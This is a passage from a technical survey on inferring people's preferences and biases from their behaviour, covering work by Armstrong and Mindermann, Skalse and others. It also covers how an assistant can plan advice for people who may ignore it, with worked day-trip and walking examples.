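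A narrow reward family removes most of this ambiguity. De Peuter and Kaski's formula for the day trip has no term for the weather and no room for an arbitrary Φ. But the designer's assumptions are what remove the ambiguity, so if the traveller cares about the view, the assistant cannot learn this from any amount of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting behaviour from several environments, such as the same bay in summer and autumn. They found that most other data sources leave much the same ambiguities within a single environment. One exception is a very large set of noisy comparisons between fragments of behaviour, which would determine the reward of everything that can happen. Noiseless comparisons would reveal less because they only rank the options, whereas the frequency of errors in noisy comparisons shows how close two options are. This inference relies heavily on people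 making errors in exactly the way the softmax rule predicts.

Another response is to keep every reward that fits the behaviour. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) describe this "feasible set" for a perfect planner and for a person whose policy falls short of the best by between L and U. The assistant has to know both limits in advance. If L is zero, raising U adds rewards to the set, because the person might be making larger mistakes. Once U reaches the largest possible shortfall, the set contains every reward function.

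### The person who never thinks of the museum

After three park choices, the assistant in the park-and-museum example put the probability that the person was the outdoor type at 95 per cent. It assumed that the person always considers both options. Suppose instead that, whatever the person's tastes, there is a one-half probability that they never think of the museum and so always pick the park. The softmax rule that De Peuter and Kaski use can represent this by giving the museum a default probability of zero for such a person.

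The assistant now has four hypotheses, each with a probability of one quarter. Someone who never thinks of the museum picks the park n times in a row with probability 1. If they do consider the museum, the probability is 0.731ⁿ for the outdoor type and 0.269ⁿ for the art type. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the outdoor type after n park choices is

(1 + 0.731ⁿ) / (2 + 0.731ⁿ + 0.269ⁿ).

| Times the person chose the park | Outdoor type, if they always consider both | Outdoor type, if they may never think of the museum | They never think of the museum |
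|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.589 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.577 | 0.830 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.511 | 0.979 |

The first two park choices slightly raise the probability that the person is the outdoor type. After that the probability falls, and it approaches one half as the park choices continue. Even an outdoor type who considers the museum would sometimes go there, so a long unbroken run of parks suggests that the person never considers the museum. In that case, their choices give no evidence about whether they would have liked it. The assistant becomes nearly certain of the bias and returns to its starting belief about the taste. If it had started 70 per cent confident in the outdoor type, it would return to 70 per cent.

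Giving the bias a lower prior probability only delays this. If that prior is 1 per cent, the probability of the outdoor type reaches 0.95 after four parks, then drops to 0.84 after ten and 0.54 after twenty.

One museum visit would raise the probability that the person is the outdoor type, who prefers parks, from 0.511 to 0.9999. The visit would rule out the bias, so the ten earlier park visits would count in full as evidence of that preference. But a person with the bias will never visit the museum unprompted, so the assistant would have to do more than watch. It could suggest the museum and see what the person does.

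### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

The assistant in this example knew which bias to look for. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an assistant could infer about a person's reward if it knew nothing about people's biases.

One model describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The assistant knows the person's exact policy π in every state, which is the best data it could have, and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π.

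Any reward function R is consistent with a person's behaviour, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs the person's actual policy, π. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the assistant adopts, its loss under some reward function that fits the data is at least half the worst possible loss.

Nobody would seriously propose a planner that ignores its input, and the usual way to exclude such explanations is Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. By this measure some absurd explanations do very well:

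- The person wants nothing and acts out of habit. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always outputs π.
- The person wants exactly what they do, at every moment. The reward is 1 for the action that π selects and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates everything they do. The reward is −1 for the action that π selects and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the lowest immediate reward.

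Each of these programs is only slightly longer than a program for π. No explanation can be much shorter than a program for π, because running its planner on its reward function produces π. So the three absurd explanations are among the simplest possible.

Favouring simpler explanations doesn't even distinguish a reward from its opposite. If we negate the reward in a sensible explanation and have the planner reverse the sign before it plans, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. A traveller who loves gardens and plans well is therefore about as simple an explanation as one who hates gardens and plans against their own preferences. An assistant that wrongly chose the second explanation would steer the traveller away from every garden.

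Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to specify which choices count as mistakes. People from different cultures disagree about this, and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgements. If the conjecture is wrong, the damage to their argument is limited, because Occam's razor gives no reason to prefer the sensible explanation over an absurd one of equal length.

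The comparison of lengths depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could give the sensible explanation the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages that can express basic operations, such as flipping a sign, in few symbols. They also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, which doesn't help, and requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex. That requirement excludes the three explanations above, but one could still explain half of the person's actions as habit and the other half as exactly what the person wants to do.

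Watching the person in more environments would have separated the view lover from the boat lover, but it doesn't necessarily help here either, because one can extend the same absurd explanations to every new environment. The assistant needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, assumptions about what people plausibly want or what counts as roughly rational. Behaviour alone can't supply them. People must share many of them already, since they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake.

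Evidence from inside the decision process might also help. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will beat her. These goals are opposites, but we could tell them apart by checking whether her algorithm estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. To do that, we would have to know what the parts of the algorithm mean, which is hard for a program and much harder for a brain.

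The argument seems sound as a proof about an assistant that knows nothing about people, but nobody needs to build such an assistant. De Peuter and Kaski's person model assumes that people tend towards actions with higher Q-values, which rules out the perverse garden hater. The remaining practical questions are how much a designer has to assume and how much harm a wrong assumption does.

### Learning the biases, or assuming them

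Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to assume as little as possible. They first assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who perversely minimises the negative of their reward also plans the same way everywhere. So they added one of two further assumptions, either that the assistant knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

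One method trains a neural network to imitate the person's planner. When the rewards for some tasks are known, the network learns from those tasks how the person turns rewards into actions. The method then holds the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards until the network reproduces what the person did. When no rewards are known, the network first learns to imitate an optimal planner on simulated tasks, and the method then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

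Shah and colleagues tested both versions on twelve simulated people who moved around small grids. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half of them also chose noisily. Each method's score was the percentage of the maximum true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward. Networks that assumed optimal choice averaged 67 per cent, and networks that assumed softmax choice averaged 80 per cent. Learning the planner gave about 90 per cent with some known rewards and 86 per cent with the near-optimal start. Without that start the score was close to zero, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

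Using a neural network to learn the planner reduced precision. With an optimal person, an exact planning algorithm scored 98 per cent, while the learnt planners scored 86 to 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss far outweighed the benefit of learning biases, though their full results look more favourable to learning. The exact planner also did well with biased people who chose without noise, but it scored under 9 per cent with two of the noisy ones and averaged 72 per cent over all twelve people. The bigger obstacle for a day-trip assistant is data, because the method used 8,000 demonstrations and the traveller will make a few dozen choices.

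Assuming a specific bias takes far less data, and the bias may even help the assistant infer the reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, modelled a range of biases, each by changing one part of the equation that defines Q-values. For example, lowering the discount factor makes a person short-sighted, and inflating the probabilities of good outcomes makes them optimistic. They then simulated people with each bias and had an assistant that knew the bias infer the reward. In small random MDPs, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some strength at which the assistant learnt more than it did from a perfectly rational person.

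In a driving simulation, an assistant learnt more about drivers' preferences when they planned less far ahead. Each driver had to merge into traffic, and the assistant tried to infer which of four possible levels described how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they cared about speed, so the assistant learnt almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead did the same unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they went off the road to overtake. The assistant gained about half of the available information from these three-step drivers. Chan and colleagues also proved that softmax choices can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect ones, because the errors provide information about the person's reward.

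A bias helps the assistant infer people's tastes when it makes people with different tastes behave more differently. Never thinking of the museum makes them behave more alike, so the assistant would learn nothing from such a person's park visits, even if it knew about the bias from the start.

If the assistant gets the bias wrong, the advantage disappears. When Chan and colleagues' assistant treated biased people as ordinary softmax choosers, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting belief. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because they couldn't see as far as the large one, and the assistant concluded that they valued the two about equally. The assistant often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, or a different form of short-sightedness from the real one. These results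 come from simulated people with one bias each, whereas real people have several at once.

### How wrong the person model can be

Every model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so it matters which errors an assistant can tolerate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this for the three standard models: a perfect planner, a softmax chooser, and a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly.

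Suppose people turn rewards into behaviour by a rule g, while the assistant assumes a rule f. With unlimited data, the assistant will settle on some reward that would produce the observed behaviour under f. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every reward the assistant could settle on is equivalent to the true one, for example because it ranks all policies in the same order. They also require that f can explain any behaviour that g produces, because otherwise it is unclear what the assistant would conclude. A second version of the definition allows an error of up to ε, measured using distances between rewards that put an upper bound on how much a person could lose when the assistant plans with the wrong one. Ordinary numerical distance is unsuitable because two rewards can be numerically close and still lead to very different behaviour.

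They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for robustness in each of the three models. All three tolerate some errors. With a softmax chooser, for instance, a wrong β doesn't change the inferred ranking of policies if the data are unlimited and the reward can take any scale. An assistant that assumes β = 1 when β is really 2 will just infer rewards twice as large as the true ones. A wrong β matters more with little data and a fixed list of candidate rewards, as in the earlier park example.

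Even small errors in the discount factor or the transition function can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose a person with γ = 0.99 is working towards a goal thirty steps away. They value it at 0.99³⁰, or 74 per cent, of what it would be worth to them now. An assistant that assumes γ = 0.95 expects them to value it at only 21 per cent. To explain why they keep going, it has to conclude that the goal is worth about three and a half times as much to them as it really is. The same error matters less for a day trip, which has fewer steps. Over twelve steps, the assistant overestimates the goal's value by a factor of about 1.6.

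Even an assistant with an accurate model of the transition function can infer the wrong reward, because people act on what they believe about the world. Someone who wrongly thinks that the museum closes at noon will skip it in the afternoon, and an assistant that overlooks the false belief will read this as a lack of interest.

### A person who forgets

False beliefs often come from forgetting. In the model of decaying memories by Zhu and colleagues, θ describes how unreliable the person's memory is. At each step, the memory m takes in the latest observation o and action a, and may also lose or alter something older:

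m_t ~ f_θ(m_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1}).

The person then works out what the world is probably like, using Bayes' rule correctly but on the corrupted memory. If õ_i and ã_i are the observations and actions as the person now remembers them, their belief about the present state is

b̃(s_t) ∝ Σ p(s₀) O(s₀, õ₀) Π_i T(s_{i−1}, ã_{i−1}, s_i) O(s_i, õ_i),

where the sum runs over all the ways the earlier states could have gone. Unlike the lost robot, the forgetful person can't simply update their previous belief, because an observation that they remembered a moment ago may now be missing, and everything they concluded from it has to change as well. Finally, they choose an action by the softmax rule, with Q-values that depend on θ. They know that their memory is poor and plan around it.

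The assistant sees the real observations and the person's actions. To infer θ and the current memory exactly, it would have to cover every possible corrupted history, and the cost of this grows faster than exponentially with time. Zhu and colleagues approximate it with a nested particle filter. The filter keeps a set of candidate values for θ, and for each value a set of candidate memories that a person with that θ might have. After each action it does the following:

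1. It updates every candidate memory with f_θ, so that some of them lose an observation.
2. It computes the belief that each memory would lead to, and how likely a person with that belief would be to take the observed action.
3. It raises the weight of the memories that made the action likely, and raises the weight of each θ according to how well its memories did as a group.

Suppose the person turns back just before a junction to look at something they have already seen. If, to use invented numbers, someone with perfect memory would do this with probability 0.02 and someone with very poor memory with probability 0.6, this one action multiplies the odds of very poor rather than perfect memory by 30.

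In the T-shaped maze that Zhu and colleagues used as a test, the person starts in a hallway between the room with the object and the two arms, only one of which shows the same object. They see only the squares next to them, and they earn more the sooner they reach the correct arm. At every step, they forget each stored sighting of the object with probability θ. With θ = 0.4, a single sighting has only about a 22 per cent chance (0.6³) of surviving three steps, so it makes sense to look more than once.

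Simulated people with perfect memory took one step down, saw the object and went straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4 they stayed to collect several sightings. At θ = 0.7 they forgot on the way and went back to check. With no memory, they skipped the room and guessed, since looking would not have helped. An observer who didn't know about θ might mistake the return trips for indecision and the guess for carelessness, although each person was doing the best they could with the memory they had.

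To test the filter, Zhu and colleagues drew θ from eleven values between 0 and 1 and had the assistant watch 100 steps. Most of the improvement in the estimate of θ came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. The average error had fallen by 90 per cent after 45 steps and by 95 per cent after 78, and was 0.0087 at the end. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the filter took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because people with those two values often act alike.

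An assistant could then stay silent, remind the person of something they had seen, or tell them which way to go, with a larger penalty for telling than for reminding. It learnt to stay silent when θ was 0.3 or less, to give reminders and some directions when θ was between 0.3 and 0.9, and to give more directions when θ was 0.9 or more.

These results are encouraging about inferring a bias, but they don't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the assistant knew that everyone in the maze wanted to reach the matching object. It also knew the maze's layout and how memories decay, and the true θ was always among its candidates. This resembles the easier of Shah and colleagues' two settings, where some rewards are known. If the goal were hidden as well, a person who skipped the room and walked straight to the left arm might have no memory, or might like the left arm.

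## Choosing advice is a different problem from choosing actions

An assistant that only gives advice relies on the person to change the plan, so the result of a suggestion depends on how the person reacts as well as on how the world works.

De Peuter and Kaski build this into the assistant's decision problem. The states are the same as in the person's problem, but the assistant's actions are pieces of advice. If the assistant gives advice a′ in state s, the probability of reaching state s′ is

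𝒯_ω,θ(s′ | s, a′) = Σ_a π̂(a | s, a′; ω, θ) T(s, a, s′).

The sum is over every action the person might take, weighted by its probability under the person model π̂. Suppose the model predicts that someone who hears "have you considered the museum?" will add the museum with probability 0.6, add the park with probability 0.3 and leave the plan alone with probability 0.1. Nothing else is random in the day-trip problem, so these are also the probabilities of the three possible next plans.

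If the assistant knew ω and θ, this would be an ordinary MDP. Since it doesn't, it faces a family of MDPs, one for each combination of tastes and biases, and has to advise without knowing which one it is in. De Peuter and Kaski call this a "generalized hidden-parameter MDP", in which both the transitions and the rewards depend on fixed parameters that the decision-maker can't see. The reward parameters determine how good each plan is and also influence how the person responds to advice, so the assistant can learn about rewards from those responses even though it never observes a reward.

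### The person's own idea comes first

The formalism works with any person model. The one that De Peuter and Kaski propose assumes that people settle for a suggestion only if they can't think of something better. It has two steps. The person first comes up with an idea of their own by the softmax rule, with rate β₁ and with Q̂, the Q-values as the person sees them. They then compare this idea, a, with the advised action, a′, and switch with probability

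p(a → a′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ [Q̂(s, a′) − Q̂(s, a)])).

If the two options are equally good, the person switches half the time. Comparing two options is easier than finding a good one among a hundred, so β₂ is larger than β₁. In the day-trip simulations, β₂ was ten times as large as β₁.

In this example, a person values a museum at 0, a sculpture garden at 0.8 and a park at 1, with even defaults, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 10. The table shows what they end up doing.

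| Advice | Museum | Sculpture garden | Park | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Museum | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Sculpture garden | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Park | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Recommending the museum does almost no harm, because anyone who has thought of something better ignores the advice. Recommending the sculpture garden helps on average, though it draws a few people away from the park.

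The person judges the advice by the same possibly mistaken values that produced their own idea, so suggesting a distant garden to a traveller with the 500-metre bias achieves nothing. De Peuter and Kaski tested whether the assistant needs to infer this bias, using simulated travellers, about half of whom had it. They compared an assistant that inferred the bias with one that assumed nobody had it and one that assumed everybody had it. After 11 interactions, the assistant that inferred the bias did significantly better than the other two. Before that, inferring it made no difference, since there were still good sights nearby to suggest. Inferring the bias also helped in a task about stocking a shop, where the bias was to over- or underestimate demand. In both tasks the simulated people made decisions exactly as the assistant's model of them assumed, so the results don't show how well the assistant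 would cope with people who decide differently.

Zhu and colleagues, whose 2026 model lets people refuse a good proposal because it is hard to check, set the probability of acceptance to

1 / (1 + exp(−β [ΔV − ρ g(d)])),

where ΔV is how much the person would gain from the proposal, d is how far it is from the current design, g turns that distance into a burden, and ρ says how much the burden weighs with this person. They tested it on a map with a short shared corridor that splits into four branches. The person wants to reach the end of one branch, and the assistant doesn't know which. That end is worth 9.5 but lies six steps from the start. With g(d) = d² and ρ = 0.3, the penalty for proposing it straight away is 0.3 × 36 = 10.8, so even someone who wants to go there will probably refuse. The end of the corridor is worth only 1.5, but the penalty is 1.2, so the person will probably accept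 it. From there, the goal is a gain of 8 for a penalty of 4.8.

An assistant that planned two proposals ahead, including what it would learn from each answer, got the person to the goal in 51.5 per cent of runs. The best assistant that planned only one proposal ahead did so in 21.5 per cent. When checking was easier, at ρ = 0.18, the extra planning brought no benefit.

### When the best action is bad advice

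In the museum and park example, even the worst advice does almost no harm. Advice can do more harm when one decision leads to another and the person may follow the first piece of advice but not the second. Dieckow and Murena (2026) show this in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* with two forks, which we can picture as a walk. At the first fork, the left path leads to a café worth 0.5. The right path leads to a second fork, where going right reaches a viewpoint worth 1 and going left ends in a bog worth −1. The best route is to go right twice. A walker without help goes to the café and gets 0.5, but if they reached the second fork, they would pick a path at random.

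Dieckow and Murena's person model is simpler than the two-step one. At each fork, the walker follows the advice with acceptance probability α and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Suppose the assistant advises the best route. At the second fork, the walker goes right with probability α + (1 − α)/2 = (1 + α)/2 and left with probability (1 − α)/2. The expected value of standing there is the difference between these, which is α. The walker gets that far with probability α and otherwise goes to the café, so the whole walk is worth

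(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × α = (1 − α)/2 + α².

Subtracting the 0.5 that the walker gets alone leaves α(α − ½), which is negative when α is between 0 and ½. The walk is worth 0.4375 at α = 0.25, its lowest possible value, 0.6875 at α = 0.75, and 1 at α = 1. The assistant should therefore recommend the café to a walker who accepts less than half of the advice.

The harm depends on the walker deciding again at each fork whether to follow the advice. If a quarter of walkers followed all advice and the rest followed none, advising the best route would be worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, and the advice wouldn't hurt at any α. The average acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so an assistant that measured only that couldn't tell which kind of walkers it was advising.

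To find the right advice, the assistant can solve a modified MDP whose transitions already include the refusals:

T_α(s, a′, s′) = α T(s, a′, s′) + (1 − α) Σ_a π_own(a | s) T(s, a, s′),

where π_own is the person's own policy. This is De Peuter and Kaski's sum with a particular person model put in. Dieckow and Murena call the best policy in this MDP user-optimal, and the best policy in the original one task-optimal. Their lemma states that in every state, a person who receives user-optimal advice does at least as well as they would alone, and at most as well as someone who acts perfectly. The lower bound holds because the assistant can always recommend what the person was going to do anyway. The lemma requires the assistant to know α and the person's own policy.

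Five experiments used a grid where a simulated user earned a reward of 1 for reaching a target and lost 0.01 per step. Landmarks attracted or repelled the user, which could take them off course. The assistant knew the task's reward, unlike the day-trip assistant, and needed to learn only about the user.

- With 20 random sets of attractions and a known user, user-optimal advice earned more on average than task-optimal advice, and its results varied less. The gap was widest when α was low.
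- When the assistant had α wrong, results suffered most if it greatly overestimated it.
- An assistant that started without knowing the user and updated a belief after each step matched one that knew the user from the start, on a map with strongly repellent zones and α up to 0.3. Task-optimal advice did significantly worse there.
- With a user who moved at random, which the assistant's model did not allow for, the same assistant did about as well as task-optimal advice.
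- When acceptance fell exponentially over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the critical states.

### Planning for partial acceptance

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, had already analysed the general case of this mixture of advice and habit. They proved that for any α strictly between 0 and 1, there is some problem in which advising the best policy leaves a person worse off than no advice, by an arbitrarily large margin. The threshold of one half is therefore particular to the walk. In one of their examples, with a discount factor of 0.5, a plan that would be best if always followed does harm unless the person follows it more than 95 per cent of the time. The plan sends the person into a situation that they would normally avoid and handle badly, as when a doctor is advised to prescribe an unfamiliar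 treatment.

Acceptance rates well below 95 per cent seem to be common. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71 per cent of the time, and a World Health Organization figure of about 50 per cent for long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness. Refusing advice can be the better choice. The merchants' overrides lowered profitability by 5.8 per cent overall but raised it for products whose sales were growing, perhaps because the tool had little past data on those products.

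When α is above some level, the assistant can advise as if the person always complied. As α falls below that level, the best advice changes at a finite number of thresholds until it matches the person's own habits. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also found that α doesn't matter when the person's action affects only the immediate reward, because the best action is then always the best advice. A doctor who sees unrelated patients one after another is in roughly this position, unlike a traveller whose morning choice limits the afternoon.

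The loss depends a great deal on what the person does when they ignore the advice. If the assistant plans for full compliance in a standard problem about when to repair a machine, an owner who by default never repairs it loses up to 13.3 per cent of the achievable return. An owner who by default repairs it once it has broken down loses at most 4 per cent.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that if the assistant knows only a range for α, planning for the lowest value in it gives the best guarantee. The person will then do at least as well as they would alone, whatever the true value in that range. This fits the grid experiment, where overestimating α did the most damage, but planning for too low a value can also reduce the person's reward. On the walk, an assistant that plans for α = 0.25 recommends the café. If α is really 0.9, the walker gets 0.5, when advice to take the best route would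 have given them 0.86. The assistant also won't discover its error, because the walker would have gone to the café anyway, so it can't tell from their choice whether they follow advice.

Experiments with people raise doubts about using a single α. *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the players of a game short tips that an algorithm had derived from earlier players' games. The tips substantially improved performance, but players followed some tips more than others, and they combined the tips with their own experience to find strategies that the tips didn't contain. A model that assumes a person's own policy is fixed can't represent this learning. People may also move only part of the way towards a recommendation. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their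 choice. A participant who started one unit further from the recommendation than another typically ended 0.925 units further away, so people barely moved. Explaining the recommendation made no statistically detectable difference.

### When to say nothing

In the mixture model, someone who ignores the advice may still happen to do what it recommended. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that a person who refuses advice always does something else. At the second fork, a walker without advice goes right half the time. If the assistant advises going right and α is 0.25, the walker goes right with probability 0.625 in the mixture model but only 0.25 in the second model. In the second model, advising an action makes it less likely whenever the person would have chosen it unprompted with a probability above α, so it can be better to stay silent.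 For example, an expert who finds the right move 95 per cent of the time but accepts only 90 per cent of advice would do better without any.

Chen and colleagues therefore let the assistant defer, which means it says nothing and the person acts as usual. Because constant prompting is annoying, they also give the assistant a fixed penalty c for each piece of advice. They prove that whenever the best policy under this penalty gives advice, giving it and continuing with the best advice afterwards is worth at least c more to the person than silence for the rest of the task. A designer who finds c hard to choose can limit the expected number of suggestions instead.

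They tried this in a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird crosses a map collecting stars and avoiding walls. The simulated players accepted most advice with probability 0.9, but accepted advice to make the boldest move with probability 0.7. With c = 0.3, a greedy player who always went for the nearest stars received almost no advice in the first part of the map, which had many stars and hardly any walls. A careful player who focused on avoiding walls received advice there, but received little in the second part, which was nearly all walls.

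Redundant advice may make a person less attentive to later advice, an effect that a fixed penalty captures only roughly. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models this effect directly, giving the example of a driver whose car warns of a collision every day as they park in their own garage. The probability that the person accepts advice changes after each decision. It falls by 30 per cent of its current value if they get advice they didn't need. It rises by 30 per cent of the distance to 1 if the advice saves them from a mistake, or if they ignore it and get the decision wrong. After five needless warnings in a row, someone who started out following all advice will follow the next warning with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. One useful warning would raise this to about 0.42.

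The assistant can't see the acceptance probability, so it keeps a belief about it and plans ahead. Steyvers and Mayer simulated people who were always right in familiar situations and right 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar ones, with an assistant whose advice was always correct. In a run of 100 decisions, people made 91 per cent of decisions correctly with well-timed advice, 85 per cent with constant advice and 77 per cent with no advice. In a broader set of simulations with the same settings for the person, the figures were 86.6, 83.6 and 65.1 per cent. Most of the benefit there came from giving advice, and timing it well added only three points. When people were right just 70 or 80 per cent of the time in familiar situations, the best policy was to give advice on every decision.

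The model includes no data from people, and it assumes that people can tell what they would have done without the advice. It also doesn't separate the act of advising from its usefulness. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) separates them in a model of patients who use a therapy app. Being asked to do an exercise and doing it can each change a patient's later engagement, and the app can also recommend nothing. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a learned policy for when to show AI support to human participants on image and email tasks. The policy helped more when people followed the advice, so good timing doesn't remove the problem of getting people to accept it.

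### Changing the choice or the chooser

An assistant can also avoid refusals by restricting what the person may do. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an AI agent narrows the available actions and the person chooses among those left. In a study with 1,600 participants playing a game about containing wildfires, people using the system did better than either people or the AI agent alone. However, people give up some control, because they can't choose an action that the system has wrongly removed.

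*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) goes further and lets the assistant change the parameters behind the person's decisions. Its main example is a patient with an injured shoulder who wants to recover but keeps skipping physiotherapy. The patient plans perfectly, but with a very low discount factor or an exaggerated sense of how unpleasant the exercises are. Telling this patient to exercise would achieve little, since skipping the session already seems best to them. The assistant can instead raise the discount factor, for instance by having the patient imagine the future vividly, or make the exercises seem less unpleasant with a badge or an encouraging message. Each effect lasts for one decision.

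A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose every session brings the patient one step closer to recovery, recovery is worth 10, a session costs 1, and giving up is worth 0. With k sessions to go, carrying on is worth

10γᵏ − (1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹).

| Sessions to go | γ = 0.5 | γ raised to 0.8 | γ = 0.5, cost halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
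| 4 | −1.3 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| 5 | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

The patient exercises unprompted with one or two sessions to go. With three to go, either intervention will get them to the session, and with four, only the patience intervention will. With five or more, neither is strong enough. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy always has this form in their model: do nothing while no intervention would work, intervene once one would, and stop once the person continues unprompted. If each intervention carries a large penalty, the assistant starts later, when fewer are needed to reach the goal.

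Because this model of a person has few parameters, the assistant could fit it within a few simulated episodes, whereas a general-purpose learning method needed hundreds. The assistant also outperformed every alternative in 9 of 12 tests in which the simulated people differed slightly from the model. It did badly when it misjudged how far the person was from their goal. Even an assistant with full knowledge struggled when the burden varied at random from one decision to the next. The model leaves out habituation, people's known tendency to respond less to a prompt the more often they see it.

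This assistant earns its reward when the patient reaches the goal, regardless of the value the patient's own reward function assigns to the effort. Nofshin and colleagues therefore want such systems used only for people who already have a long-term goal, and say that the AI must not change that goal. But having a goal doesn't determine how much effort it is worth. A more far-sighted person, with γ = 0.8, who values recovery at 4 would also skip sessions until there were two to go. That choice is sensible, but the person's attendance looks the same as the short-sighted patient's.

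## Planning advice while the reward is still uncertain

When two people with different rewards behave alike, an assistant can sometimes find advice that they would respond to differently. Whether it should give that advice depends on how it could use the response and what the person would lose if the advice were poor. The two simplest ways to plan under uncertainty ignore what the assistant could learn from the response.

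After the person went to the park ten times in a row, the assistant was almost certain that they never think of the museum, and was back to about even odds between the outdoor type and the art type. The outdoor type values the park at 1 and the museum at 0, and the art type values them the other way round. If the assistant plans only for the most likely reward, it assumes the person is the outdoor type, which has a probability of 0.511, and suggests the park or says nothing every week from then on. The person would have gone to the park anyway, so the assistant never finds out if it is wrong.

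An assistant that picks the outings itself can make the best single choice by planning for the average reward. If we add back the sculpture garden, worth 0.8 to both types, that choice is the garden, because the park and the museum now average about 0.5 each. But when the assistant only gives advice, the person's tastes also affect whether they follow it. The table shows one day's results if the person's own idea is the park and they compare it with the advice at a switching rate of β₂ = 2.

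| Advice | Art type accepts | Outdoor type accepts | Average value of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.50 |
| Sculpture garden | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Museum | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The museum is the best advice, even for a single day, because the art type usually accepts it and the outdoor type usually doesn't. Averaging the rewards before planning replaces the two types with one imaginary person who likes the park and the museum equally.

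### What a reply is worth

The museum suggestion also changes the belief. The art type accepts with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881 and the outdoor type with probability 0.119, so if the person accepts, the probability of the art type rises to

0.5 × 0.881 / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119) = 0.881.

If they refuse, it falls to 0.119. The assistant learns more from one reply than it did from ten visits, because this bias only stops the museum from coming to mind and doesn't affect the comparison once someone has mentioned it. If the person also refused to consider the museum when prompted, as the traveller with the 500-metre limit does with distant sights, both types would refuse and the assistant would learn nothing about the person's tastes.

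The value of information is how much a reply is expected to improve the assistant's later decisions. To calculate it, we find the value of the best decision after each possible reply, average over the replies, and subtract the value of the best decision without a reply. Suppose the person asks the assistant to book next Sunday's outing and can't change the booking. The value of hearing their reply about the museum first depends on what else the assistant could book.

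| Other outing available | Best booking without the reply | Best booking after the reply | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| Worth 0.8 to both types | 0.8 | 0.881 | 0.081 |
| Worth 0.9 to both types | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the last row, the assistant would book the other outing whatever the person said, so the reply is worth nothing. In the middle row, the reply is worth little for one Sunday, but if the assistant has ten Sundays to book, the gain is 0.81, which could justify a suggestion that lowers the person's reward that day.

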